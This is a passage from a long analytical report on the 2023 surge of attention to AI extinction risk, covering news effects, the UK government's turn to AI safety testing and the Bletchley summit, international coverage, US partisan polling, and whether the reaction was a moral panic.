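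According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, three leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil all compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, and presented its arrival as inevitable but its effects as uncertain. João Magalhães, one of the study's two researchers, argued that treating AI as inevitable had served the interests of large technology companies. He thought newspapers should have given more space to people who wanted to resist the technology.

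### What a news item does to its readers

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more public awareness of such risks, tested whether individual news items change people's minds. In December 2022 it showed an article or video about extinction from AI to ten groups of Americans and Dutch people recruited through the survey website Prolific. Before and after, participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated the chance that AI would do so. *Paper Summary* reports that, on average, 40 percent added AI to their list or moved it up, and that the mean estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

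In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with newer items and seven groups of 50 Americans. After seeing an item from *The Economist*, 52 percent of one group added AI to their list or moved it up, as did 48 percent of the group given Yudkowsky's *Time* article. For two items from Fox News, the figure was only about 30 percent. Participants trusted Fox less than the other outlets, but the items also differed in content and length, so trust may not explain the gap.

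These surveys probably overstate the influence of news coverage. They had no comparison group that read about something else, and participants answered the second set of questions right after seeing the news item. Some may have repeated what they had just read or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The answers people gave before they saw any news item are more useful for explaining 2023. The share who named AI without prompting as a possible cause of extinction rose from 6.9 percent in December to 12.3 percent in April, an increase of 78 percent. The Observatory writes 178 percent, which is the April figure as a percentage of the December one.

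With 500 people in the first round and 350 in the second, chance could shift the 5.4-point difference by about 4 points either way. The December sample was also partly Dutch, and neither sample was representative. One commenter on the December study noted that 74 percent of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The increase is probably real, because YouGov found a similar one in Britain, but its size is uncertain.

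At least 80 percent of each group surveyed in April 2023 knew of ChatGPT, but only about 12 percent of participants thought of AI when asked about extinction. When the Observatory asked Americans again, the figure was 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in a later survey. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto calls this a rough measure and admits that some participants did not take the questions seriously. The rise from 12 to 15 percent is small enough to be chance, even though Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit all took place between those two surveys.

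### Old habits, new material

Journalists already preferred danger, conflict and famous names in 2021, when few of them were writing about extinction from AI. These habits seem to change slowly. Vasterman's book includes a study of about four million articles in the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf*, which found no increase in waves of news between 1950 and 2014. The study gives no support to the idea that the modern press had become more excitable, though it covers only one newspaper and ends well before ChatGPT. In 2023, journalists had different events to report, as new chatbots, public letters and a famous scientist's departure from Google all came within a few months.

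The news media therefore amplified public attention to extinction risk. They seem to have increased attention much more than concern, since YouGov found Americans about as worried in November as in April. Nobody can say how large the surge in attention would have been with calmer reporting, because no country or period had the same events and a different kind of press.

News values had a clearer effect on which warnings spread. They help explain why Hinton's resignation was international news while the 2022 survey of AI researchers went almost unnoticed, since the survey contained only percentages from people unknown to readers. Burrell told the Columbia Journalism Review that the coverage had overshadowed another important story, the concentration of money and power in the few companies building these systems. That change was gradual and could continue without a newsworthy event such as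 a resignation or an open letter.

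## Why the British government adopted the issue

In March 2023 the British government thought it was too early to regulate the models behind chatbots. Eight months later it hosted an international summit about the catastrophes such models might cause. Newspapers in many countries had carried the same warnings, so news coverage alone cannot explain why Britain acted first. What the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted and who was advising him also mattered.

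### From growth to safety

Sunak took office a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The economy was weak, and he hoped technology would help it grow. His government's AI white paper of March 2023 presented Britain as a future "AI superpower" and warned that rules aimed at large language models risked stifling innovation. But it also promised "careful attention" to such models, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, so the government had room to change course.

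The government then put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The announcement mentioned safety, but the main aim was to secure "sovereign capabilities", meaning Britain's ability to develop and use such models itself. Matt Clifford, who ran an investment firm for start-ups and chaired a government research agency, helped design the taskforce. According to TIME, it was based on the team that had organised Britain's supply of COVID-19 vaccines.

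On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He also announced the summit that month and said the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research.

Later in June Ian Hogarth took charge of the taskforce, and the government turned it towards safety. Hogarth was a technology investor who had signed the pause letter and written a widely read article in the *Financial Times* against a "race to God-like AI". He told the House of Lords on 12 September that when he arrived 11 weeks earlier, the technology department had one person with a background in machine learning, who had left a PhD to advise the minister (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected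 oral evidence*, 2023). By September Hogarth had recruited ten experienced researchers.

The government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce that month. In November it put the group "on a permanent footing", according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. By then the group's purpose had changed from helping Britain build and adopt powerful AI to testing other people's AI for dangers.

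### What happened on 24 May

The fullest account of the Downing Street meeting comes from TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which cites two people with knowledge of it. After a polite discussion of AI's economic benefits, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. He also invited them to the summit and got them to agree to early testing of their models.

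The question assumes a declaration that had not yet been published when the prime minister met the three AI executives. *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), which the UK government published on the day, dates the meeting to 24 May. The extinction statement came out on 30 May, and no other declaration fits the description. The pause letter was already public, but it did not compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war, and none of the three executives had signed it.

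Sunak may have heard about the extinction statement before it was published, since its organisers were privately collecting signatures in late May. Or the people who described the meeting to TIME, for an article about 20 months later, may have merged two events from the same week. Either way, the statement's publication cannot have prompted the meeting or anything Sunak said there.

TIME's main claim, that it was Sunak who brought up the risks, could still be right. The official announcement confirms that the group discussed "existential threats", along with disinformation and national security, but does not say who raised them. It mentions neither a summit nor access to models. Those plans may not have been ready to announce, or they may have taken shape in the following days.

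### Who persuaded whom

Ritchie and colleagues give the executives a larger role. Drawing on a 2024 Politico article, they write that the three men discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Their account is compatible with Sunak raising the risks, but not with TIME's report that his government was already planning a summit.

In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already recommended a global summit on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019. The committee thought the technology's real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines.

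According to *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), efforts to persuade the government began well before May. Henry de Zoete, who had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, joined Downing Street in 2022. He told Simon Case, then head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. De Zoete arranged for the executives to brief the British government too. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing deepfake of the prime minister's own voice. Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI threatened human existence.

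Hinton also warned a minister, Alex Burghart. One former official told Dunn that the government had at first worried about a "Terminator 2 scenario" in which chatbots launched nuclear weapons. Hinton was more concerned about persuasion. He reportedly said that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence on Twitter might get people to do.

If Dunn is right, Sunak surprised the executives in May by raising a subject that their own companies had been raising with his office for months. Their surprise is therefore weak evidence that the concern began with him. However, Dunn relies heavily on officials who spoke anonymously some three years later, and some of the dates are imprecise. For example, the account places Hinton's warning shortly after the release of ChatGPT, but Hinton did not say publicly that he had changed his mind until the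 following spring.

Private warnings had also reached Downing Street earlier, with little effect. In The Spectator Australia's *Mind games* (2023), a former member of a Downing Street team assembled by Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, recalls AI researchers telling the team that they were much closer to superintelligence than people realised. Johnson mentioned "pink-eyed terminators" in a 2019 speech to the United Nations. Even de Zoete's warning to Case came before the white paper that called regulation premature.

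Other critics blamed advisers linked to effective altruism. Byline Times (2023) focused on Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher and supporter of the movement who had joined the taskforce's advisory board. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and when Open Philanthropy gave the company a grant in 2017, he was advising Open Philanthropy and living with its executive director. Titcomb (2023) reported in *‘This is his climate change’* that before collapsing, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had awarded grants to three of the six research organisations working with the taskforce, though one had returned the money and another had never received it. *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), in the online magazine spiked, declared that "the weirdos have captured Westminster".

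The timing counts against this as an explanation of the original decision, because Hogarth formed the advisory board after he arrived in late June, when Sunak had already announced the summit. The advisers known to have been involved earlier mostly had other backgrounds. De Zoete had worked for the Conservative minister Michael Gove and for Vote Leave, the campaign to leave the European Union, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) credits much of the work to Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had advised the technology department and its predecessor since about 2022.

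Clifford's known ties were to the companies. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a report by the campaign group The Citizens, found that Hassabis and another DeepMind cofounder, Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in Clifford's firm. Such ties help explain how the executives got the government to listen, but not why Sunak agreed with them.

Effective altruism probably had more influence over how the taskforce worked than over why Sunak wanted one. The government needed experts who could test models for catastrophic risks within months, and it had few places to find them outside the movement. One AI researcher told Titcomb that until 2023 effective altruists had been the only people thinking about the subject, though that is an exaggeration.

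### Tests instead of laws

On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak gave a speech that mentioned superintelligence, extinction and people "losing control of AI completely" (Heale, 2023, *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*). But he proposed no new law. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*). The government would first learn to test the models itself.

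Officials explained this choice to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Emran Mian, a senior civil servant, said that companies rushing to sell their models should not be "marking their own homework", and that the science of testing was too new to leave to them. Clifford added that private companies did not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but Clifford expected competition to make it much harder to delay the next model that long.

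Clifford also said the summit had to happen quickly because he expected models released in 2024 to have cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, and no one, including their makers, could predict what they would be able to do. He called the summer of 2023 "the calm before the storm". To accept this reasoning, officials had to believe that much more powerful models were coming and that the government was unprepared for them, but not that extinction was likely.

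The companies' promise of access turned out to be vague. TIME reports that the government asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request, privately admitted that it had been a mistake, and settled for testing through a chat interface. The companies agreed not to keep records of the tests. In November Clifford told the committee that the government had not asked for full weights "at this stage", which is hard to reconcile with TIME's account unless he meant only the agreements then under negotiation.

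Because the arrangement was voluntary, the government had to stay on good terms with the companies it was checking. Hogarth had made more than 50 investments in AI companies, including Anthropic, and told the Lords that he was selling those that conflicted with the unpaid job. Start-ups worried that the focus on existential risk would give the largest companies control of AI, especially if it led to licences. One lobbyist told Titcomb that this was "regulatory capture happening in real time". But without a licensing system the largest companies gained no legal protection from competitors, and not all of them liked the government's emphasis. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained, "You're putting people off AI."

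### Whether present harms were set aside

Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, told Hogarth that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth answered that the board was unfinished, that one member was a practising family doctor, and that he had chosen to deal with national security first. "It is a sequencing challenge," he said. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who testified beside him, wondered why a team with that focus did not belong in the Ministry of Defence.

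Mian told MPs that critics had "massively oversold" the division between present and future risks. The taskforce had opened each discussion at the summit with a presentation, and one on bias showed a model giving less ambitious advice when the person asking seemed to be working class. Clifford said he considered unacceptable bias a safety risk, but acknowledged that the summit had focused on catastrophe.

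The critics were therefore right about the government's priorities, but wrong if they meant that it had excluded present harms altogether. Their best evidence emerged in September 2023, when it became known that the government had disbanded an advisory board on data ethics, created five years earlier to deal with subjects such as bias in AI. Titcomb does not establish that the government did this because of its new interest in catastrophe. Bias did not become a higher priority later. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025, under a Labour government, ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and stressed that it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

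### A policy window

The American political scientist John Kingdon developed a model of why governments suddenly take up an issue they have long ignored. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people in and around the American government, he argued that three things change largely independently. People come to see a condition as a problem, often after a striking event. Specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before any politician wants one. And politics shifts, for example when a new leader takes office or the public mood changes.

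A "policy window" opens, usually briefly, when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a political opportunity come together. Somebody still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They keep a proposal ready, wait for a problem it might solve, and take both to a politician who has a reason to act.

ChatGPT's release made AI a problem for the British government to address. In the foreword to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a minister called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation then kept the subject in the news while the government was deciding what its taskforce was for.

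Several proposals were also available, including the pause, licences for powerful models, independent testing and an international summit. In Kingdon's model, proposals survive if they seem practical and fit the values of the people in power. Sunak's government disliked regulation, and it could fund a testing team and hold a summit without an Act of Parliament. It adopted those two proposals but not the pause or the licences, although campaigners and Altman had asked for more.

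The political opportunity came largely from Brexit, which left Britain looking for a role of its own. Britain also had no leading British-owned AI company, since Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Dunn concludes that the only role left for Sunak was to bring other countries together. Shabbir Merali, who had developed AI strategy at the Foreign Office, told Titcomb that AI safety was "a big opportunity for global Britain". A former government adviser said of Sunak, "He's zeroed in on it as his legacy moment."

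De Zoete and Clifford fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs well. Both knew the companies and had access to the prime minister. *Henry De Zoete*, an official UK government biography, credits de Zoete with leading the work on both the institute and the summit. Clifford helped design the taskforce and then led the summit preparations with Jonathan Black, a former diplomat.

Kingdon's model is easy to fit to any decision once it has been made, so a good fit proves little. Comparing moments is a better test. Cummings's team had advisers who were worried about AI and a prime minister who talked about killer robots, but the public had not seen a machine that made the worry seem urgent. By March 2023 Sunak and de Zoete were in place and ChatGPT had been released, yet the white paper still put growth first. By June the main visible change was the wave of public warnings. This suggests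 public attention mattered, although the white paper had probably taken months to write and may have been out of date when it appeared.

Very few people were involved in the decisions. Accounts of who persuaded Sunak name about a dozen people in all, and only 19 days passed between the Downing Street meeting and his speech in June. Parliament did not vote on the change, and voters were not demanding it as a priority, though most Britons told YouGov that June that the government should have plans for threats from AI. Public attention gave Sunak's advisers and visitors a chance to persuade him, and their access to him let them change policy within weeks.

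Sunak then took the issue to other governments. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported two weeks before the summit that he was pressing them to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". A version of that phrase appeared in the final declaration. Clifford told MPs that in the summer he would probably have been satisfied just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

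A policy that depends on a few people can also change when their views change. In November 2025 Sunak, by then out of office, told the columnist Parmy Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were working well with the institute voluntarily. In *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, Olson (2025) interpreted this as a considerable softening of his view. But Sunak had already opposed rushing to regulate in 2023, when he was warning about extinction.

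## Differences between countries, and the missing party divide

People in most of the world could use ChatGPT from the day OpenAI released it, but few governments reacted as strongly as Britain's. Comparing countries therefore gives a rough test of whether the chatbot alone caused the alarm in 2023. If it did, attention to catastrophic risk should have risen about equally wherever people could use it. Uneven attention would mean that other differences between countries probably mattered too, such as the local press, the presence of AI companies or the work of safety organisations.

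The test is rough partly because people who have access to chatbots don't necessarily use them. In YouGov's poll of 7 to 11 April 2023, 63 percent of Americans who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Age may account for much of this gap, since young adults use chatbots more and were also more worried in that poll. But if use itself makes people worry, people in a country could have stayed calm because few of them had tried a chatbot.

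### Extinction in the news of 27 countries

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared online news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An OpenAI model identified 16,312 articles that described a negative effect of AI and sorted those effects into categories. Existential risk, which here included loss of control as well as extinction, appeared in 7.2 percent of the articles. About half covered harm to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal problems, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy.

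The share of articles that mentioned existential risk was 9.0 percent in both Europe and the Middle East, 6.7 percent in North America, and lowest in Africa. Existential risk was a small part of the coverage of AI's harms in every region, and North America did not give it the most attention despite having most of the leading AI companies.

These figures show the mix of coverage, not the amount, so a country whose newspapers published ten times as many articles about AI could have the same percentage. The period is also too long to show where attention rose first in 2023. The model's labels matched human judgement only moderately well, so labelling errors may explain some of the gap between Europe and North America. Most importantly, every article was in English and free to read, which makes the European sample a poor guide to what most Europeans read.

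*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, looks more closely at six countries, but it groups extinction and loss of control with ordinary failures of AI systems. This combined category appeared most often in Israel, in 21.4 percent of articles about AI's harms, and in the United States, in 20 percent. It is too broad to show whether extinction itself got more attention in those countries.

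Coverage in the six countries differed more clearly on other harms. Economic, social and environmental damage appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. Australian outlets wrote the most about people misusing AI, and American outlets the least. South African and Israeli articles covered discrimination and toxic content most often, which Allaham and colleagues suggest may reflect the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East. Journalists seem to have connected AI to worries their countries already had.

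### Extinction on Swedish opinion pages

Sweden is a useful comparison because its main newspapers are not in English and it had no frontier AI company. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces published between 2000 and 25 October 2023. It found 318 that mentioned AI, 74 of which were really about it.

Three academics read the 74 pieces and judged whether risk was part of the main argument. They found arguments about short-term risks, such as police using biased facial recognition, in 31 pieces, and arguments about long-term risks, meaning hypothetical or existential ones, in 11. The other 32 contained no argument about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but short-term warnings increased more.

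The argument that AI could cause human extinction clearly reached Swedish readers. Of the 42 Swedish pieces about risk, 11 (26 percent) dealt with the long term, well above the 7.2 percent for existential risk in the 27 countries. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because opinion writers choose their own subjects and the Swedish category is broader.

The argument over extinction and present harms also reached Swedes early, before any of the famous open letters of spring 2023. On 18 February, more than a month before the pause letter, an article in the Gothenburg newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later the same newspaper ran a piece whose title means roughly "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, one of the researchers behind the study, had co-written that piece, so a colleague classified it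 instead.

The long-term warnings came from very few people. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces, and people from industry wrote or co-wrote the other three. One mathematician was responsible for four. No computer scientist, politician or nonprofit wrote about long-term risk. A handful of academics got extinction onto the opinion pages, but Swedish politicians did not take it up. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that the European Union was making the important decisions about AI, which gave Swedish politicians less reason to take a position than British politicians had after Brexit.

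### English, companies or campaigners

According to research that Bruinsma and colleagues summarise, American news about generative AI focused more on business and technological development, while British and Australian news focused more on regulation and security. Indian coverage was mostly about companies' technical progress.

The European Union was busy with its AI Act, which was mainly about ordinary uses of AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes China's government as combining rapid innovation with state management of the risks, though China also signed the Bletchley declaration. Japan used its 2023 chairmanship of the G7 group of rich democracies to start international talks on rules for generative AI.

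A shared language may explain some of these differences, because journalists in London could reuse an American open letter or interview within hours. It cannot explain all of them, since African outlets that publish in English gave existential risk the least attention of any region, while the argument appeared readily in Swedish.

Where AI companies are based explains little about news coverage, since North America's figure is modest. It matters more for government policy, because Rishi Sunak could invite three chief executives to Downing Street, and one of them already worked in London.

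The location of safety organisations better matches which governments took up the issue. American nonprofits published both open letters, and Britain, the first government to make the issue a priority, had academic centres at Oxford and Cambridge that had studied existential risk for years. But Britain and the United States also had an English-language press and leading AI companies, so comparing them with other countries cannot show which of the three advantages mattered most. Sweden had no English-language press or leading AI company, and its politicians stayed quiet, but one country is very little evidence.

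Multi-country polls from 2023 about extinction from AI are hard to find. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about the growing use of AI in daily life. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 34 percent of people worldwide were more concerned than excited and 42 percent were equally concerned and excited. In the United States, 50 percent were more concerned than excited. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries.

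The events of 2023 may not have caused this American lead. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 37 percent of Americans were already more concerned than excited, higher than the worldwide figure in 2025. Public concern also poorly predicts which governments will act. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people in different countries strongly support regulation, tend to prefer safety to innovation, and would rather have public authorities than companies in charge. If people in many countries want similar things, their wishes cannot explain why Britain moved first.

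### Agreement on the danger, less on the remedy

Democrats and Republicans in the United States disagree sharply about many other risks, including climate change, but not about whether AI could threaten human existence. Both had access to the same chatbots and heard the same warnings in 2023.

The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* describes a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters that ran from 18 to 21 July 2023 and made the news in August. Seventy-five percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, a difference well within the margin of error.

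The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and its announcement gives the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83 percent in one place and 86 percent in another. As in the Ipsos poll that May, people could also agree that the risk existed without being worried about it. These problems probably raised the totals, but they do not explain why voters from the two parties gave nearly the same answer.

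The parties did differ over AI in daily life. In Pew's August 2023 survey, 59 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 46 percent of Democrats. The lack of a party divide was therefore specific to the question of human survival.

They were also less willing to create a new regulator. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked about a federal agency for AI similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Seventy percent of Democrats were in favour, compared with 56 percent of independents and 36 percent of Republicans. Monmouth interviewed only about 220 Republicans, but the 34-point gap between them and Democrats is too large to be chance.

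The AI Policy Institute, by contrast, reported that Republicans supported a federal agency by two to one. The two results are closer than they look. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reports that 30 percent of all voters in the institute's poll were unsure about the agency. If the same share of Republicans were unsure, two to one would mean about 47 percent in favour and 23 percent against. Only 4 percent had no opinion in Monmouth's January poll, so it probably counted as opponents some Republicans who might have been unsure in the institute's July poll. The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration may also have put some Republicans off.

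The parties were closer when pollsters asked about regulation in general. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2023) found that both Democrats and Republicans worried more about too little regulation of chatbots than too much. According to Governing (2023), 39 percent of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats feared that the government would go too far. AI Impacts reviewed American polls from the period and concluded that support for regulation was similar in both parties.

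Elected officials showed a mix of the two patterns. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023. Democratic and Republican officials had fairly similar views of what AI would do, but Republicans were less supportive of policies to address it. By 2023, however, a majority of the Republicans supported government regulation, though they seem to have remained wary of a new federal agency to write the rules.

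### Why the parties had not split

The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people take many of their political opinions from leaders in government and the media. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper about immigration, summarises later research finding that these leaders sway opinion most when an issue is complex and people know little about it. AI in 2023 met both conditions. Voters could have divided quickly if party leaders had taken opposite sides, but the leaders had not. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, were working on the same licensing plan in the Senate.

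The issue was also new, so people who had never thought about extinction from AI had no party line to repeat and may have answered pollsters from a general feeling about machines. If so, the agreement between the parties was shallow, and cues from their leaders could easily have changed it.

Both parties were also divided internally over AI. California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after several Democrats in Congress opposed it. Tech Brew describes a growing conflict among Republicans between populists who distrusted technology companies and the party's allies in Silicon Valley. A leader who took a firm position on AI risked an argument within their own party.

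Democrats and Republicans may have agreed for different reasons. Allaham and colleagues compared American news outlets by political leaning in their six-country study. When outlets on the right covered the safety of AI systems, they tended to write about extinction and loss of control, while those on the left tended to write about unreliable systems with weak safeguards. In the 27-country study, existential risk also appeared more often on the right, in 9.1 percent of articles compared with 6.8 percent on the left.

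Outlets on both sides also accused AI of bias. Some on the right complained that chatbots favoured left-wing views, while some on the left reported that facial recognition had led police to arrest an innocent pregnant woman. A conservative and a liberal could both tell a pollster that AI was dangerous while meaning different dangers. The samples from the right are small, at about 460 American articles, but nothing in them suggests that conservative media treated concern about extinction as a left-wing cause.

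### From 2025 to the midterm elections

Two years later, the parties' levels of concern had converged. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that about half of each party was more concerned than excited in a June 2025 Pew survey. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) covers confidence in the people responsible for AI. The table shows answers to questions that Pew repeated.

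| Answer | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| | 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% |

The change in confidence probably has more to do with the presidency than with AI. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president in 2024, and Donald Trump, a Republican, took office in January 2025. Each party was more confident in the government when its own side ran it. Anderson and Bishop report that by March 2025, Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI more than they trusted their own country.

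Party leadership explains the change in concern less well. Most of the increase among Democrats came before Trump returned to office. The share who were mostly concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023, while Biden was president, and only 5 more points by 2025. The fall among Republicans fits the explanation better, since their own president was by then promoting AI.

Congress did not divide neatly along party lines either. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted against a moratorium that would have limited states' power to regulate AI.

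A clearer party gap appeared in 2026. Between 18 February and 1 March, YouGov found that 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. The question did not single out AI. In September, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). "AI risks" could mean lost jobs or expensive electricity, so this does not prove that the parties had split over extinction. The result still contrasts with 2023, when Republicans were the more concerned party.

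Majorities of both parties still wanted more action. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March. ScienceBlog reported that 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little about AI. As the November midterm elections approached, 71 percent of voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). In another poll, conducted in October, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

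Neither party had clearly made the issue its own. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 42 percent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29 percent chose Republicans. Sixteen percent gave no opinion, compared with 4 to 6 percent on each of the poll's other six issues. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also reported a Democratic advantage that month. But *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which Republicans had a small lead.

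## Was it a moral panic or a hype cycle?

Critics of the extinction warnings have compared 2023 to a moral panic, in which a society overreacts to people who seem to threaten its values. Others have compared it to a hype cycle, in which expectations of a new technology rise too high and then collapse. Both comparisons imply that the attention had more to do with how people react to news than with AI itself.

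### The signs of a moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularised the term "moral panic" in 1972 with a study of Britain's reaction to seaside fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) divides Cohen's account into six steps. A group or condition comes to be seen as a threat to society's values, and the mass media stereotype it. Editors, bishops and politicians take a stand against it, and recognised experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The authorities find ways of coping, and the condition then fades from view or gets worse.

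In Cohen's account of moral panics, experts arrive later to explain a threat that others have identified, but in 2023 experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped raise the alarm. Cohen thought the order of events could vary, so this difference does not rule out a moral panic.

In *Moral Panics*, the sociologists Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) describe a moral panic as a scare about "folk devils", people whom the public blames for threatening its way of life. They look for five signs: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility.

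Concern can be measured by opinion polls, media coverage and lobbying. Coverage and lobbying clearly increased in 2023, but it is less clear that public worry did, since Americans told YouGov they were no more worried in November than in April.

The 2023 warnings fit the hostility criterion for a moral panic poorly. In *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, Goode (2008) finds it hard to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil. The obvious candidates were the heads of AI companies, but they signed the extinction statement, and the British prime minister asked for their help. Hinton did not blame Google. Some of the fiercest hostility came from critics of the warnings. Techdirt, for example, labelled Nirit Weiss-Blatt's review of 2023 "ai-doomerism-was-funded-by-a-cult".

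In a moral panic, consensus means that at least part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious, and that wrongdoers are causing it. American voters of both parties largely agreed that AI could threaten humanity, but AI researchers argued about it in public from the start. *On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) suggests that such open disagreement has become normal since the 1960s, because experts who dispute an alarming claim can now reach the public more easily.

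Internet searches about existential risk rose suddenly and soon fell in 2023, as in a volatile scare, but concern in the polls was much steadier. Critcher writes that panics may end because a more dramatic problem replaces them, new laws seem to solve the problem, its symptoms decline, or critics discredit the people who raised the alarm. The Bletchley summit may have reassured some people, and critics did investigate the AI safety community's funding that autumn. But AI kept improving, so the symptoms did not decline.

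Garland also separates moral panics from reactions to physical hazards such as nuclear disaster or global warming. In a moral panic people disapprove of somebody's conduct, while a physical hazard mainly makes them afraid and uncertain. Extinction from AI fits better with the hazards, though the two categories can overlap, because an argument about a hazard can turn into one about how people ought to live.

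### Disproportion depends on the size of the risk

The remaining sign is disproportion, which means that people are more concerned than the actual harm justifies. Some sociologists doubt that anyone can measure this. Goode disagrees and gives LSD as an example. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called it "the greatest threat facing the country today", worse than the Vietnam War. The following year, a poor study claiming that LSD damaged chromosomes got wide publicity, but a careful refutation in 1971 got much less.

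Researchers could examine LSD users and count how many came to harm. Nobody can count past extinctions caused by AI, so a judgement of proportion has to start from an estimate of the future. One crude method is to multiply the chance of extinction by the number of people alive, about 8 billion. Yann LeCun put the chance of a catastrophe below 0.01 percent, while Hinton's range started at 10 percent. If both men meant extinction, the expected numbers of deaths are:

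LeCun: less than 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000

Hinton: at least 0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million

COVID-19 killed about 7 million people in three years, according to CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. AI would deserve less concern than the pandemic did by LeCun's estimate, and over a hundred times as much by Hinton's. Anyone who calls the 2023 reaction disproportionate has therefore already decided, at least roughly, which estimate is closer to the truth.

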